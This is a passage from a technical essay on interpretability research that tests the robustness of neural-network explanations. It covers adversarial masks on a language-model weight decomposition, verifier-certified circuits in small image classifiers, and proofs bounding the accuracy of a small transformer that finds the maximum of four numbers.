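For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, and setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. At 160 steps, the masked model does much worse than uniform guessing because it confidently predicts the wrong words. The team calls the decomposition somewhat robust to about 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160.

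All five rows describe the same decomposition. Someone who stopped the search at 20 steps would have reported a divergence of 0.83 and might have thought the explanation nearly complete. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, so its maximum is unknown. No search with a limited number of steps can rule out greater damage. Ruling it out would require a proof that covers every allowed mask, and verification programs have so far produced such proofs for circuits in much smaller networks.

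### How much robustness to demand

The team argues that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In theoretical models of how networks store many circuits in few neurons, idle circuits leak a little noise into the computation. The network still works because the leaks point in different directions and mostly cancel. But an unrestricted search can keep the leaks that push one way and remove the rest, as in the example with 10,000 small pushes. To hold up under such a search, an explanation would have to list nearly every circuit as necessary on every input, even though one would not want to say that the network is using the idle ones.

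The remedy is to make the search use the same r for a given piece on every text in a batch. A real flaw in the decomposition will do harm on many texts under one setting, while noise changes direction from text to text and partly cancels. If the directions of the 10,000 small pushes are independent from text to text, the best shared setting for 128 texts produces an average shift of only about 350ε per text, compared with 5,000ε when each text has its own setting.

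This is a good argument against attacks tailored to one input, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the divergence of 40.2. The search that produced that figure already shared its settings across 128 sequences. Sharing weakens the effect of noise without removing it, and with tens of thousands of adjustable numbers a search may still find a setting that suits one batch. The published divergences come from the same texts that the search attacked, so the masks would need to be applied to new texts. If the damage carried over, the decomposition would have a systematic flaw, and if it vanished, the search had fitted noise. The team writes that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and that they expect much higher robustness to be achievable.

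The princess attack needs a separate defence because it uses a single prompt, so nothing can be shared across prompts. The team let the search control only pieces that were marked in the original decomposition as necessary for predicting some part of that prompt, and drew the other masks at random. This kept the search from using the thousands of idle pieces. With 205 pieces per token and three tokens that can affect the prediction, the search controlled roughly 600 pieces. Some of these may still contribute little more than noise to the prediction of "her".

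The best evidence that adversarial masks can reveal real computation comes from another prompt, "< u , v", after which the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The team found a graph of 158 pieces for this prediction and then deleted the pieces that write the output of the second layer's attention. They tested the deletion in three ways:

| Setting | Probability of ">" after the deletion |
|---|---|
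| Graph, everything else removed | about 1.000 |
| Graph, adversarial masks | 0.021 |
| Intact model | 0.015 |

This attention layer looks irrelevant when everything else is removed, but it is essential in the intact model. Only the adversarial test also shows that it is essential. Deleting a component from the intact model involves no search, so the result has not been fitted to noise.

Deletion can also mislead, a familiar problem with zero ablation. In the last layer, deleting one attention piece essentially destroys the prediction, but deleting all the others in the graph lowers the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. The team thinks that piece matters because it sets the usual size of the activations, not because it computes anything sophisticated.

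A search can also produce an artefact by breaking up a mechanism that needs several rank-one pieces. For example, an idle mechanism might consist of two pieces whose effects offset each other. The network always runs them together, but the search can switch on one without the other. The team acknowledges that testing the pieces separately is stricter than testing whole mechanisms, and doesn't know how much difference this makes in practice.

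An adversarial failure is more convincing if a few strong pieces cause it, if the same masks are also harmful on new texts, and if deleting the pieces from the intact model changes the output too. A failure that requires thousands of tiny adjustments on a single text is probably noise.

The team also suggests a middle course between random and unrestricted masks, concentrating the search on combinations of pieces that are necessary on other texts in the batch. Researchers demand robustness partly because they want to combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the first text and another explains the second, running both sets together should give the right output on both texts. A decomposition that survives every mask will pass this test, because the combined set is one of the allowed masks. But combining explanations requires only that the masks built from such sets work, which is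 a much weaker requirement. A failure on one of these masks would be hard to dismiss, since the network really uses each part of the combination.

For now, they propose a practical standard of robustness to the ablations that someone might really carry out. Suppose an engineer wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology and removes the pieces that matter only in biological texts. The model should behave as before on all other texts. The engineer's choice is very unlikely to line up with the noise on some unrelated text, and if it did, the model would do worse only on that text.

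This standard suits editing. The team tested this by redirecting one emoticon piece so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, although conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and the team says it picked an easy case. The standard is less suitable for claims about unusual inputs. A deployed model runs with every mask at 1, and only the strength of each piece's response changes with the input. Two strong pathways that balance on the princess prompt may not balance on a more unusual one. A large adversarial effect shows that the balance exists and suggests where to look for an input that upsets it, but does not show that such an input exists.

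### What a robust decomposition can still miss

A decomposition could pass the test under every mask and still be incomplete. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) points out that all current methods of this kind look for the smallest set of pieces that reproduces the output. If two mechanisms do the same job, the method needs only one of them. Suppose either mechanism alone raises the right word's probability to 0.9999. Once the decomposition marks the first as necessary, switching the second on or off hardly changes the output, so no mask can reveal that the decomposition has left the second out.

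The paper tested this on a toy model with two attention layers, a vocabulary of 16 tokens and built-in redundancy. The decomposition missed many of the attention pieces, and their redundant counterparts ended up in Δ, which is supposed to contain nothing important. The paper also found preliminary evidence of the same problem in a decomposition restricted to CSS, the language that styles web pages. Another decomposition, restricted to code that uses two Python data libraries, seemed to capture everything relevant.

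Redundant mechanisms, like GPT-2 small's backup heads, matter because they may not stay redundant on rare inputs. If the first mechanism fails on an unusual input, the model might rely on the second, and an explanation that had passed every adversarial test on ordinary text would have left out the second mechanism.

It is also unclear how much the pieces depend on the network and how much on the particular run that found them. The Goodfire team repeated the decomposition with five random seeds and matched each rank-one piece to the most similar one in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for decompositions before training. So the runs agree far more than they would by chance, but they do not find the same pieces. The team suspects that a network may have a family of equally faithful decompositions.

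Finally, the search looks for the worst masks but not the worst text. Training, including that of the network that predicts g, minimises an average over sampled text, and a very rare error hardly changes that average. The team also counts a piece as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million, so a piece that the model needs on one token in ten million would fall below the threshold even if the decomposition had isolated it perfectly.

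## Certified patching: circuits in small image classifiers

The Goodfire team could only search for harmful masks, but a verification program can prove an upper limit on the damage in much smaller networks. Hadad and colleagues used such a program to find and check circuits in four image networks. They call ablation "patching" and name the property closest to worst-case ablation after it.

Three of the networks classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, takes a picture of a runway and predicts a number for steering an aircraft. The digit network has 34 neurons in layers of 13, 11 and 10, and each neuron counts as a component. In the other networks, the components are filters, each of which scans the image for one pattern. The CIFAR-10 network has 72 filters, the traffic-sign network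 has 48 and TaxiNet has 8.

### Two kinds of robust circuit

Let f(z) be the network's output on image z, and r(z) the values the remainder takes on z. Let c(z, a) be the circuit's output on z when the remainder takes the values a. A circuit is input-robust over a region Z if, for one fixed replacement a₀,

|c(z, a₀) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

It is patching-robust on an image x if

|c(x, r(z)) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.

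Patching-robustness is therefore worst-case ablation, and its allowed set is the set of values that images in Z produce in the remainder.

In the experiments, the output is the network's raw score for the correct class or, for TaxiNet, the predicted number. The region contains every image whose pixel values each differ by at most ε from those of a chosen test image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 is about two and a half of the usual 256 levels, a change a person would hardly notice.

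### How a verifier compares a circuit with its network

A verifier works out what range of outputs a set of inputs can produce. The simplest method, interval propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit for each number through the network layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of how this loses precision. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, interval propagation gives a range of −4 to 4. But the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The computed range is too wide because interval propagation doesn't account for y₁ and y₂ depending on the same inputs.

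Better verifiers track this by bounding each number with linear functions of the original input. Most of these networks' neurons are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. If a neuron's input can only be positive, or only negative, the linear description is exact. If it can range from −1 to 1, the verifier has to enclose the ReLU's bent graph between straight lines. At an input of 0, the upper line allows an output of 0.5, though the true output is 0. This slack builds up over the layers.

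When the bounds are too loose to settle a query, the verifier can split it into two cases, one where a neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative, and bound each separately. If the signs of k neurons' inputs are undetermined, there may be 2^k cases, so a hard query can run out of time. Hadad and colleagues generally limited splitting to 45 seconds per query.

To compare a circuit with its network, the method joins the two into one model. For input-robustness, both halves receive the same image, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs. Bounding each half separately would give a much looser result. Suppose the network computes 2x₁ and the circuit 1.9x₁, with x₁ between −1 and 1. The two separate output ranges show only that the outputs differ by at most 3.9. In the joined model, both halves use the same x₁, so the difference is 0.1x₁, which is at most 0.1 in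 absolute value.

For patching-robustness, the joined model takes two images. The full network runs on z, which varies over the region, and the circuit runs on the fixed image x. Extra connections copy the remainder's activations from the full network into the circuit's half.

The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and works back from the output. It tests each component in turn and removes it only if the verifier proves that what is left is still robust, so every circuit it returns comes with a proof of robustness.

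### How mean-ablated circuits fared

Hadad and colleagues also ran the same search with ordinary zero and mean ablation, keeping a removal if the circuit stayed within δ on three test images of the same class. They then used the verifier to check whether the resulting circuits were patching-robust.

| Network | ε | δ | Zero-ablated circuits that held | Mean-ablated circuits that held | Mean-ablated size | Certified size | Time to certify |
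|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 64.1 of 72 | 65.6 of 72 | 90 minutes |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 19.2 of 34 | 17.0 of 34 | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 33.4 of 48 | 34.3 of 48 | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 5.4 of 8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits held in 100% of cases by construction and were about the same size as those from the ordinary searches. The ordinary searches took less than a third of a second on average. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits took about 75 seconds per filter and still kept nine-tenths of the network, so they explain little about which filters matter.

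The percentages exclude cases where the final check timed out, which were 2% of cases for TaxiNet, 6% for GTSRB, 12% for MNIST and 31% for CIFAR-10. The true CIFAR-10 figure for mean ablation could be anywhere from 23% to 54%, depending on how the missing cases would have turned out.

The mean-ablated circuits in the table passed one test and then failed a different one, so the table doesn't show that mean ablation gives the wrong answer about half the time. If z is the same image as x, the remainder takes its true values and the patched circuit reproduces the network exactly, however poor the circuit is. A failure therefore means that a tiny change to the image, acting only through the remainder, can shift the output by more than δ. Mean ablation doesn't test for that, because it holds the remainder fixed. Within the small region that certified patching covers, the remainder keeps most of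 its information about x, so certified patching doesn't test whether the circuit could work without that information.

The results for regions of different sizes on MNIST bear this out.

| ε | Mean-ablated circuits that held | Certified size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 93.0% | 11.3 of 34 |
| 0.009 | 64.8% | 16.8 |
| 0.010 | 55.7% | 17.0 |
| 0.050 | 1.2% | 23.2 |

In the smallest region, the certified circuits have 11 neurons, compared with 19 for the mean-ablated ones, because the remainder still does much of the computation. As ε approaches zero, even an empty circuit would pass. In a related experiment, the search once removed every neuron and the result was still certified. If the network's own output varies by less than δ across the region, the test doesn't require a circuit. A small certified circuit is therefore informative only if the region is wide enough for the remainder to change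 substantially.

### Varying the image

For input-robustness, Hadad and colleagues set the remainder to zero and let the image vary. They compared their certified search with one that checked only the three original images.

| Network | ε | δ | Circuits from the ordinary search that held | Ordinary size | Certified size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
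| MNIST | 0.01 | 2.0 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 0.001 | 5.0 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Adding a few components was enough to make the circuits provably robust. On MNIST, the certified circuits included an average of 4.1 neurons that were missing from the ordinary circuits, and left out 0.8 that the ordinary circuits included. In one CIFAR-10 example, a picture of a bird, the certified circuit had an extra filter in the first layer. Of the filters kept in that layer, only this one responded positively to the part of the image where an adversarial change was concentrated. The filter wasn't needed to pass a check on the original picture alone. This is a single example, but it resembles the problem of components that act only on rare inputs.

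The ordinary search is a weak baseline, though. It wasn't tested on perturbed images, and it kept removing components as long as the gap stayed below δ. It probably often finished with a gap just under the limit, which a slight perturbation could push over. Testing perturbed images as well, or searching with a stricter δ, would take little extra computation and might remove much of the certified search's advantage. The paper doesn't report either comparison.

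The share of circuits that hold also depends on the measure. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the winning digit keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary MNIST circuits held, up from 19.2%. Only 6% held when all ten scores had to stay within 4 of the network's. The main measure covers only the correct class's score, so even a certified circuit could choose a different class from the network if another score rose enough.

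### Finding the smallest circuit

A search that removes components one at a time can get stuck. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes v₁ − v₂ + v₃, where v₁ and v₂ both equal ReLU(x) and v₃ equals x. For x between 0 and 1, the output is x. Setting any one of the three to zero changes the output, so the search keeps them all. But v₁ and v₂ cancel, so v₃ alone would have been enough.

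Adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as adding v₁ does to the circuit with only v₃. If additions never did this, one pass of the search would always end with a circuit that contains no smaller faithful circuit. To see why, suppose the final circuit did contain a smaller faithful circuit, one that lacked some component k. When the search tested k, the circuit without k included that smaller circuit, so it would have been faithful too, and the search would have removed k.

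Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding components to a circuit preserves its robustness guarantee. The circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, meaning that its output stays within δ of the network's for every image in one region and every remainder value from a second region, which must contain the first. The possible activations must also mix freely, so that if some components take their values from one image and the rest from another, a third image in the region would produce the same combination. Adding a component to the circuit replaces its patched value with the value it computes itself. Because mixtures are allowed, the original guarantee already covered that value, so the worst-case error cannot increase.

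Free mixing is a strong assumption. The activations of two neurons that read the same pixels tend to rise and fall together, and there may be no image that makes one high and the other low. Real networks will usually violate the assumption to some degree. The proof that the circuit contains no smaller faithful circuit depends on this assumption, but the proof that the circuit itself is faithful does not.

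When additions are safe, we can also compute a lower limit on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Call a set of components a blocking set if removing it from the full network breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every known blocking set. On MNIST, the team looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons. With 34 neurons, this meant 6,579 candidate sets, so the search took thousands of queries per image. Some of the circuits from the one-pass search matched the lower limit.

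### Which inputs the proofs cover

An input-robustness proof covers every image in its region, including the worst one, which random sampling would almost certainly miss. For tiny adversarial changes to a known image, the proof gives much stronger assurance than a large random sample with no failures.

But the regions surround only a few hundred correctly classified test images per network. A 7 in another person's handwriting lies outside all of them because its strokes fall on different pixels. The regions cover an unusual 7 that occurs once in 10,000 images no better than a common one. Gross and colleagues' proofs cover a whole input distribution, but for a much simpler task.

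A patching-robustness proof covers even less, because it concerns only the chosen images, and anyone can run the network to see what it does on those. The proof adds a bound on how much the unexplained components could change the circuit's output if they took the values they have on a slightly different image.

### What verifiers could handle by late 2026

Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve. The verifier they use, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition again in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. A program that two researchers had built in two months with an AI coding agent came second, settling 3,108.

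The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, more than GPT-2 small, but its benchmark had only 18 problems, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. The two vision transformers had two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each, and their problems allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255. Their designers had made them shallow and narrow and replaced the usual normalisation step so that verifiers could analyse them.

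Verification can also time out on networks trained to be easy to certify. On six such image classifiers, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each, and 14% of the checks on the worst classifier. Memory is another limit, since standard verifiers need the weights and the coefficients of their linear bounds to fit on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two processors. One method halved peak memory but made the bounds far looser in deeper networks. Another left the bounds unchanged and used 34–39% less memory on wide networks.

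Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, or failed to supply a counterexample. The winner had one such failure and the fourth-placed program had 94. A bug in the verifier can make a circuit's certificate wrong, which is why the organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

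Language adds another difficulty, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 ten-token sequences. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model and observe its outputs may have to try all of them. For images, a proof can cover many inputs at once by letting each pixel value vary within a small range. The nearest equivalent for text is to let the values in the token embeddings vary in the same way.

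Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such boxes on unmodified GPT-2 small. They studied two first-layer heads that, in Wang and colleagues' account of name completion, detect a repeated name. On 60 prompts, they tried to prove that each head's attention stays on the same token throughout a small box. With changes of up to 0.0005, they succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head and on only one prompt for the other. With changes of up to 0.002, they failed on every prompt for both heads. A circuit diagram that gives the two heads the same role therefore doesn't show how much they differ in stability.

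They also tried to certify the model's next token on 50 prompts, with changes of up to 0.002. They succeeded on 45 when they compared only the 20 likeliest tokens, and on 20 when they compared the whole vocabulary. These results are weaker than Hadad and colleagues' proofs. Beyond the first layer, the method estimates part of its error from samples and doubles the estimate for safety, so it doesn't strictly rule out a larger error somewhere in the box. The boxes are also tiny, since changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, according to the team's calibration. Each box therefore contains only one real sentence, and the certificate doesn't cover any other prompt.

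Another approach is to change the model until a proof is possible. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) did this with a GPT-2-sized model that has to close a quotation with the right kind of mark. He removed its normalisation steps, simplified its attention and neuron functions, and replaced some attention heads with short programs. The resulting circuit has three connections, and all other connections are set to zero. A solver confirmed that the circuit chooses the right mark on 1,280 fixed prompts, and that the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final residual stream.

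Somani had first tried to find circuits in the original model, but they were repeatedly almost right, not exact. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 heads. He says that the proof applies to the rebuilt model and to those 1,280 prompts, and he reports that the circuit fails on a prompt outside the list.

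## A proof with worst-case leftovers: a transformer that finds the maximum of four numbers

Gross and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) proved bounds that cover every input their networks can receive, whereas each certificate from Hadad and colleagues covers a tiny region around one image. They could do this because their networks are very small and accept only lists of four whole numbers.

### The task and the trained models

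The model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP block. It reads four tokens, each a number from 0 to 63, and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the total. On average, a copy gets 99.92% of all sequences right and makes about 13,000 mistakes.

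The team chose lists of four numbers because four was the longest length at which they could feasibly run every sequence. They therefore know the model's true accuracy and can measure how far below it each bound falls.

A model this simple can be rewritten exactly as five tables of numbers. Let tᵢ be the token in position i and q the last token, which matters separately because the model gives its answer from the last position. The score of a possible answer y is

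score(y) = D(q, y) + the sum over i of αᵢ × [V(tᵢ, y) + P(i, y)].

The model outputs the answer with the highest score. The attention weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1, and each is proportional to exp(A(q, tᵢ) + B(q, i)).

| Table | What it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | how much attention each token draws | 64 × 64 |
| B | how much attention each position draws | 64 × 4 |
| V | how attending to a token changes each answer's score | 64 × 64 |
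| P | how attending to a position changes each answer's score | 4 × 64 |
| D | how the last token changes each answer's score without going through the attention head | 64 × 64 |

Together the tables hold 12,800 numbers.

### How the model finds the largest number

The entries of A rise steadily with the size of the token and hardly depend on q. Each step up adds about 1.24 to the exponent, so a token gets roughly 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. V mostly copies the token the model attends to, putting that token's score about 22 points above the average score of the other answers. The entries of B, P and D are small. Setting B to zero changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

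In the sequence 12, 50, 49, 20, the 50 receives about 77% of the attention and the 49 about 23%, with almost nothing left for the others. If every entry of V were average, the answer 50 would beat 49 by about 12 points. But in the sequence 49, 50, 49, 49, the three copies of 49 together receive nearly as much attention as the 50, and its lead shrinks to about 1.5 points. The entries of D have an average size of 2.5, so they could overturn a lead that small.

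Copying also fails for the smallest numbers. In the model the team studied most closely, it works for every token above 5 but not for 0 to 5. Only 1,296 sequences, or about one in 13,000, consist of just those six numbers. Training would have included about 30 of them, which may be why the model never learned to copy these numbers properly. Even if the model got all 1,296 sequences wrong, its accuracy would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

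### What the theorem states

Gross and colleagues wrote programs that read a model's weights and return a number. For each program C, they proved on paper that, whatever the weights are,

C(weights) ≤ the model's true expected accuracy.

Running C on a particular model then gives a bound for that model. The right-hand side is an average over a chosen distribution of inputs, in this case one where every sequence is equally likely. The team adopted this measure of performance from causal scrubbing.

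A program that always returns 0 satisfies the inequality, and so does one that runs the model on every sequence and returns the exact accuracy. The useful programs fall in between. The argument on paper is short and applies to every model of this design, so the team measures the length of a proof by the number of operations C performs, excluding the time they spent studying the model to devise C.

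The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The researchers expect that existing methods can bound the difference, but they left this for later work. Until someone does it, the running model could in principle give a wrong answer where the proof certifies the right one by a narrow margin.

C saves work by applying worst-case ablation to the parts of the model that the explanation treats as unimportant, instead of following every part on every sequence. It gives each of these parts the allowed value that most favors a wrong answer.

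If the allowed set were defined only by the fact that the attention weights are positive and add up to 1, the worst case would put all the attention on some token other than the maximum. The model would get every such sequence wrong, and the bound would be 0%. A useful proof also has to use the fact that larger tokens get more attention.

### The cubic proof

The computation required for the team's first substantial proof grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. The proof groups the sequences by their largest token m, their last token q, and how many of the first three tokens are smaller than m. Then it shows that a few simple sequences are the worst cases in each group.

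Suppose two of the first three positions hold different small tokens, x and y. Pick a wrong answer w, and consider its lead over the right answer m. Write aₓ for the strength with which x draws attention and vₓ for how far attending to x favours w over m. Leaving out the effects of position and the fixed contribution from D,

lead(x, y) = (N + aₓvₓ + a_y v_y) / (S + aₓ + a_y),

where N and S come from the two remaining positions. If both positions held x instead, the lead would be

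lead(x, x) = (N + 2aₓvₓ) / (S + 2aₓ),

and the formula for lead(y, y) is similar. Now add the numerators of lead(x, x) and lead(y, y), and add their denominators. The result is exactly the fraction for lead(x, y) with top and bottom doubled. A fraction formed in this way always lies between the two it came from, just as a player's average over two seasons lies between the averages for each season. One of the two uniform sequences must therefore be at least as bad as the mixed one. The same argument works with unequal weights when some positions draw more attention than others.

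Checking [12, 50, 12, 20] and [31, 50, 31, 20] is therefore enough to certify [12, 50, 31, 20]. These simpler sequences contain at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the last token and one other, which may be repeated.

Order still matters slightly, because B and P depend on position. For B, Gross and colleagues prove that in the worst arrangement, the copies of the repeated token occupy either the positions that draw the most attention or those that draw the least, so C checks only those two orders. For P, C treats all the attention as falling on whichever position helps the wrong answer most. No real sequence produces that attention pattern, but the entries of P are so small that this loosens the bound only slightly.

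C also allows different parts of the model to support different wrong answers. D might add the most support to 17 while attention to some small token adds the most to 31, and C sums the two effects as if they supported the same answer. This is another worst case that never fully occurs, but assuming it means that C does not have to check all 64 answers for every combination of tokens.

That leaves 178,816 combinations to check instead of 16.8 million sequences. The last step counts the sequences that the passing combinations certify. Suppose the maximum is 50, the last token is 20, and two of the first three positions hold numbers smaller than 50. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such sequences. If 45 of the 50 possible repeated tokens pass, C certifies the 3 × 45² = 6,075 sequences that use only those 45 in the two positions. It counts the other 1,425 as failures, even though the model may get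 most of them right.

### Taking the worst case over small tokens

A proof that takes less computation can't check every combination of maximum, last token and third token, because there are too many. Gross and colleagues used the pattern in A to avoid checking them all. If the third token is well below the maximum, the model hardly attends to it, so it doesn't much matter which token it is.

In the model studied most closely, attending fully to the maximum usually puts the right answer's score at least 7 points ahead. Attending fully to another token could move the scores by about 43 points in the worst direction. The actual effect depends on how far below the maximum that token is.

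| Distance below the maximum | Largest typical effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 13 points |
| 3 | about 1.1 |
| 4 | about 0.3 |

When a smaller token is only 1 below the maximum, which token it is can decide the answer, but at 3 or more below, even the worst token can usually do little harm. For each combination of maximum, last token and number of smaller tokens, the sub-cubic proof therefore specifies a minimum distance g, typically between 1 and 5. It replaces every token at least g below the maximum with a single imaginary token that draws as much attention, and pushes the scores as strongly towards a wrong answer, as any of them could, though these two worst cases may come from different tokens. If the model still gives the right answer with the imaginary token, it also does so with any of the real tokens it replaces.

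The most straightforward search for good values of g takes longer than running the model on every sequence. But the proof only has to list the values and check that they work, which takes little computation. C counts a sequence as a failure if it contains a smaller token that is closer to the maximum than g. In the model studied most closely, about 6.9% of all sequences are counted as failures for this reason.

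The rest of the loss comes from taking worst cases separately. The contribution of D depends on the last token and the answer, while the contribution of copying depends on the maximum and the answer. Checking every combination of the three would again take cubic time, so the proof finds the worst value of each contribution separately and adds them, even though the two values may come from different sequences.

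A small adjustment recovers much of this loss. Suppose one part adds 10 points in case 1 and subtracts 10 in case 2, while the other does the opposite. Their true sum is always zero, but their separate worst cases add up to −20. If the second part depends mostly on which case applies, one can add its average for each case to the first part before looking for the minimum. The two then cancel, and only small deviations from the average need separate bounds. This raises the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% for about the same amount of computation.

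### What the shorter proofs cost

The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Bound on accuracy | Sequences that might be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% | about 13,000 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% | about 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% | about 5 million |

The third column is the team's measure of how much a proof relies on lookup instead of explanation. Brute force treats the model as one table with 64 scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof uses the five smaller tables, whose 12,800 entries round to 2¹⁴.

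For lists of four, brute force is still the sensible choice because it takes only about a minute and a half, according to Jason Gross, the study's lead author, in episode 40 of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research (Filan, 2025). But each extra number in the list multiplies the number of possible sequences by 64. For lists of 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. On models trained for lists of 20, the cubic proof ran in under two minutes and gave an average bound of 88.4%. The average bounds for lists of five and ten were 94.1% and 91.4%.

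The largest reduction in computation requires very little understanding of the model. Gross told Filan that knowing the model finds the right answer by attending to a single token is enough to get from a proof whose computation grows exponentially with the length of the list to the cubic one. The proof can treat everything else as error.

### What a bound of 95.3% allows

A bound of 95.3% allows errors on up to about 787,000 sequences, and the bound alone doesn't restrict which ones. The model could fail every time on any kind of input that makes up less than 4.7% of the total, including kinds hundreds of times as common as one in 10,000.

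The bound is weak evidence about average performance. Testing 63 randomly chosen sequences and finding no errors would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 95.3%. Testing a few thousand sequences would show that it is close to 99.9%. The proof gives certainty instead of 95% confidence, but few people would accept such a loose bound to get it.

The average also guarantees little if the mix of inputs changes. If the 4.7% of inputs that the model might get wrong were 22 times as common in use as under the uniform distribution, they could account for every input it receives.

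### The sequences that passed

C reaches its total by certifying groups of sequences and counting them, so its calculation also records which third tokens passed for every maximum, last token and number of smaller tokens. Apart from the small gap for rounding, the model is certain to answer correctly on every sequence built from those tokens, even one with a one-in-16.8-million chance of appearing.

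The average does not contain this information. Two models could both have a bound of 95.3% but different certified groups, and someone who cared about a particular sequence would need to know whether it was in a certified group. No realistic amount of sampling would provide the same assurance for long lists. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁶ lists of 20 numbers, and a bound of 88.4% means that C has certified more than 10³⁶ of them individually, though nobody will ever run the model on more than a tiny fraction of them.

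Failing to pass is much weaker evidence than passing. An average model gets about 13,000 sequences wrong, while the cubic proof leaves about 787,000 uncertified, so the model is right on roughly 98% of the uncertified sequences. With lists of four, running the model on those sequences would find every error with about a twentieth of the computation that brute force needs. With lists of 20, more than 10³⁵ sequences would remain uncertified, too many to run, and a rare failure could be anywhere among them.

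The groups do help locate errors. A sound proof cannot certify a sequence that the model gets wrong, so any errors on lists of the numbers 0 to 5 must be among the uncertified cases. Because C sorts sequences by their maximum, a reader of the record would find them under the smallest maxima. The model's average accuracy, with or without B set to zero, would not reveal them.

### Choosing different weights

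Filan objected that average accuracy is the wrong thing to bound if one is worried about a small chance of something very bad. Gross replied that one can weight the groups of inputs differently without changing the proof strategy. For any distribution over the valid sequences,

guaranteed accuracy = the total share of that distribution that falls on certified sequences.

One could also use the same cases to prove that at most a certain number of inputs fail, but Gross warned that the resulting bounds might be much worse. The guaranteed accuracy could well be 0% for someone who used the model only on sequences of numbers below 6. If an adversary chose the inputs, the guarantee would be useless unless the proof certified every sequence. The guarantee also covers only valid inputs, here four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

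Filan wondered whether this flexibility was specific to such a simple task. Gross thought it was general, because almost any proof about a network begins by dividing the inputs into cases, and a short proof is possible only if the network handles many inputs similarly.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, a follow-up from June 2026, extends the template to larger explanations by applying it to crosscoders, networks trained to reproduce the activations of all of a model's layers from a small number of active features. Instead of accuracy, it bounds the distance between the model's final activations and the crosscoder's version of them. In the plan Gross described to Filan, the proof included an encoded copy of every example in the dataset. Such a proof can give extra weight to rare examples, but it doesn't cover inputs outside the dataset, whereas the proofs for lists of numbers cover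 every valid sequence.

### The remainder is not an adversary

An obvious objection is that assuming the worst case discards information the researcher already has. Nobody is choosing the values of B, P and D to make the model fail. The weights are fixed and anyone can read them, and each part of the model makes one definite contribution on a given sequence.

The proof does discard information, and that is how it gets shorter. Using all the information would mean calculating what every part does on every sequence, which is the brute-force proof. C saves computation by assuming that all attention falls on the worst position, so it doesn't have to work out where the attention really goes. The worst-case assumption implies nothing about how the model is likely to behave. If the resulting bound is too loose, dividing the cases more finely can tighten it, but this takes more operations.

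Gross and colleagues also consider a loose bound informative, because a bound is weak when much of the model's performance depends on what the explanation leaves out. They found some support for this in proofs that simplify table A to a single pattern. The closer a model's A was to that pattern, the higher its bound tended to be, and in the clearest case this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in bounds between models.

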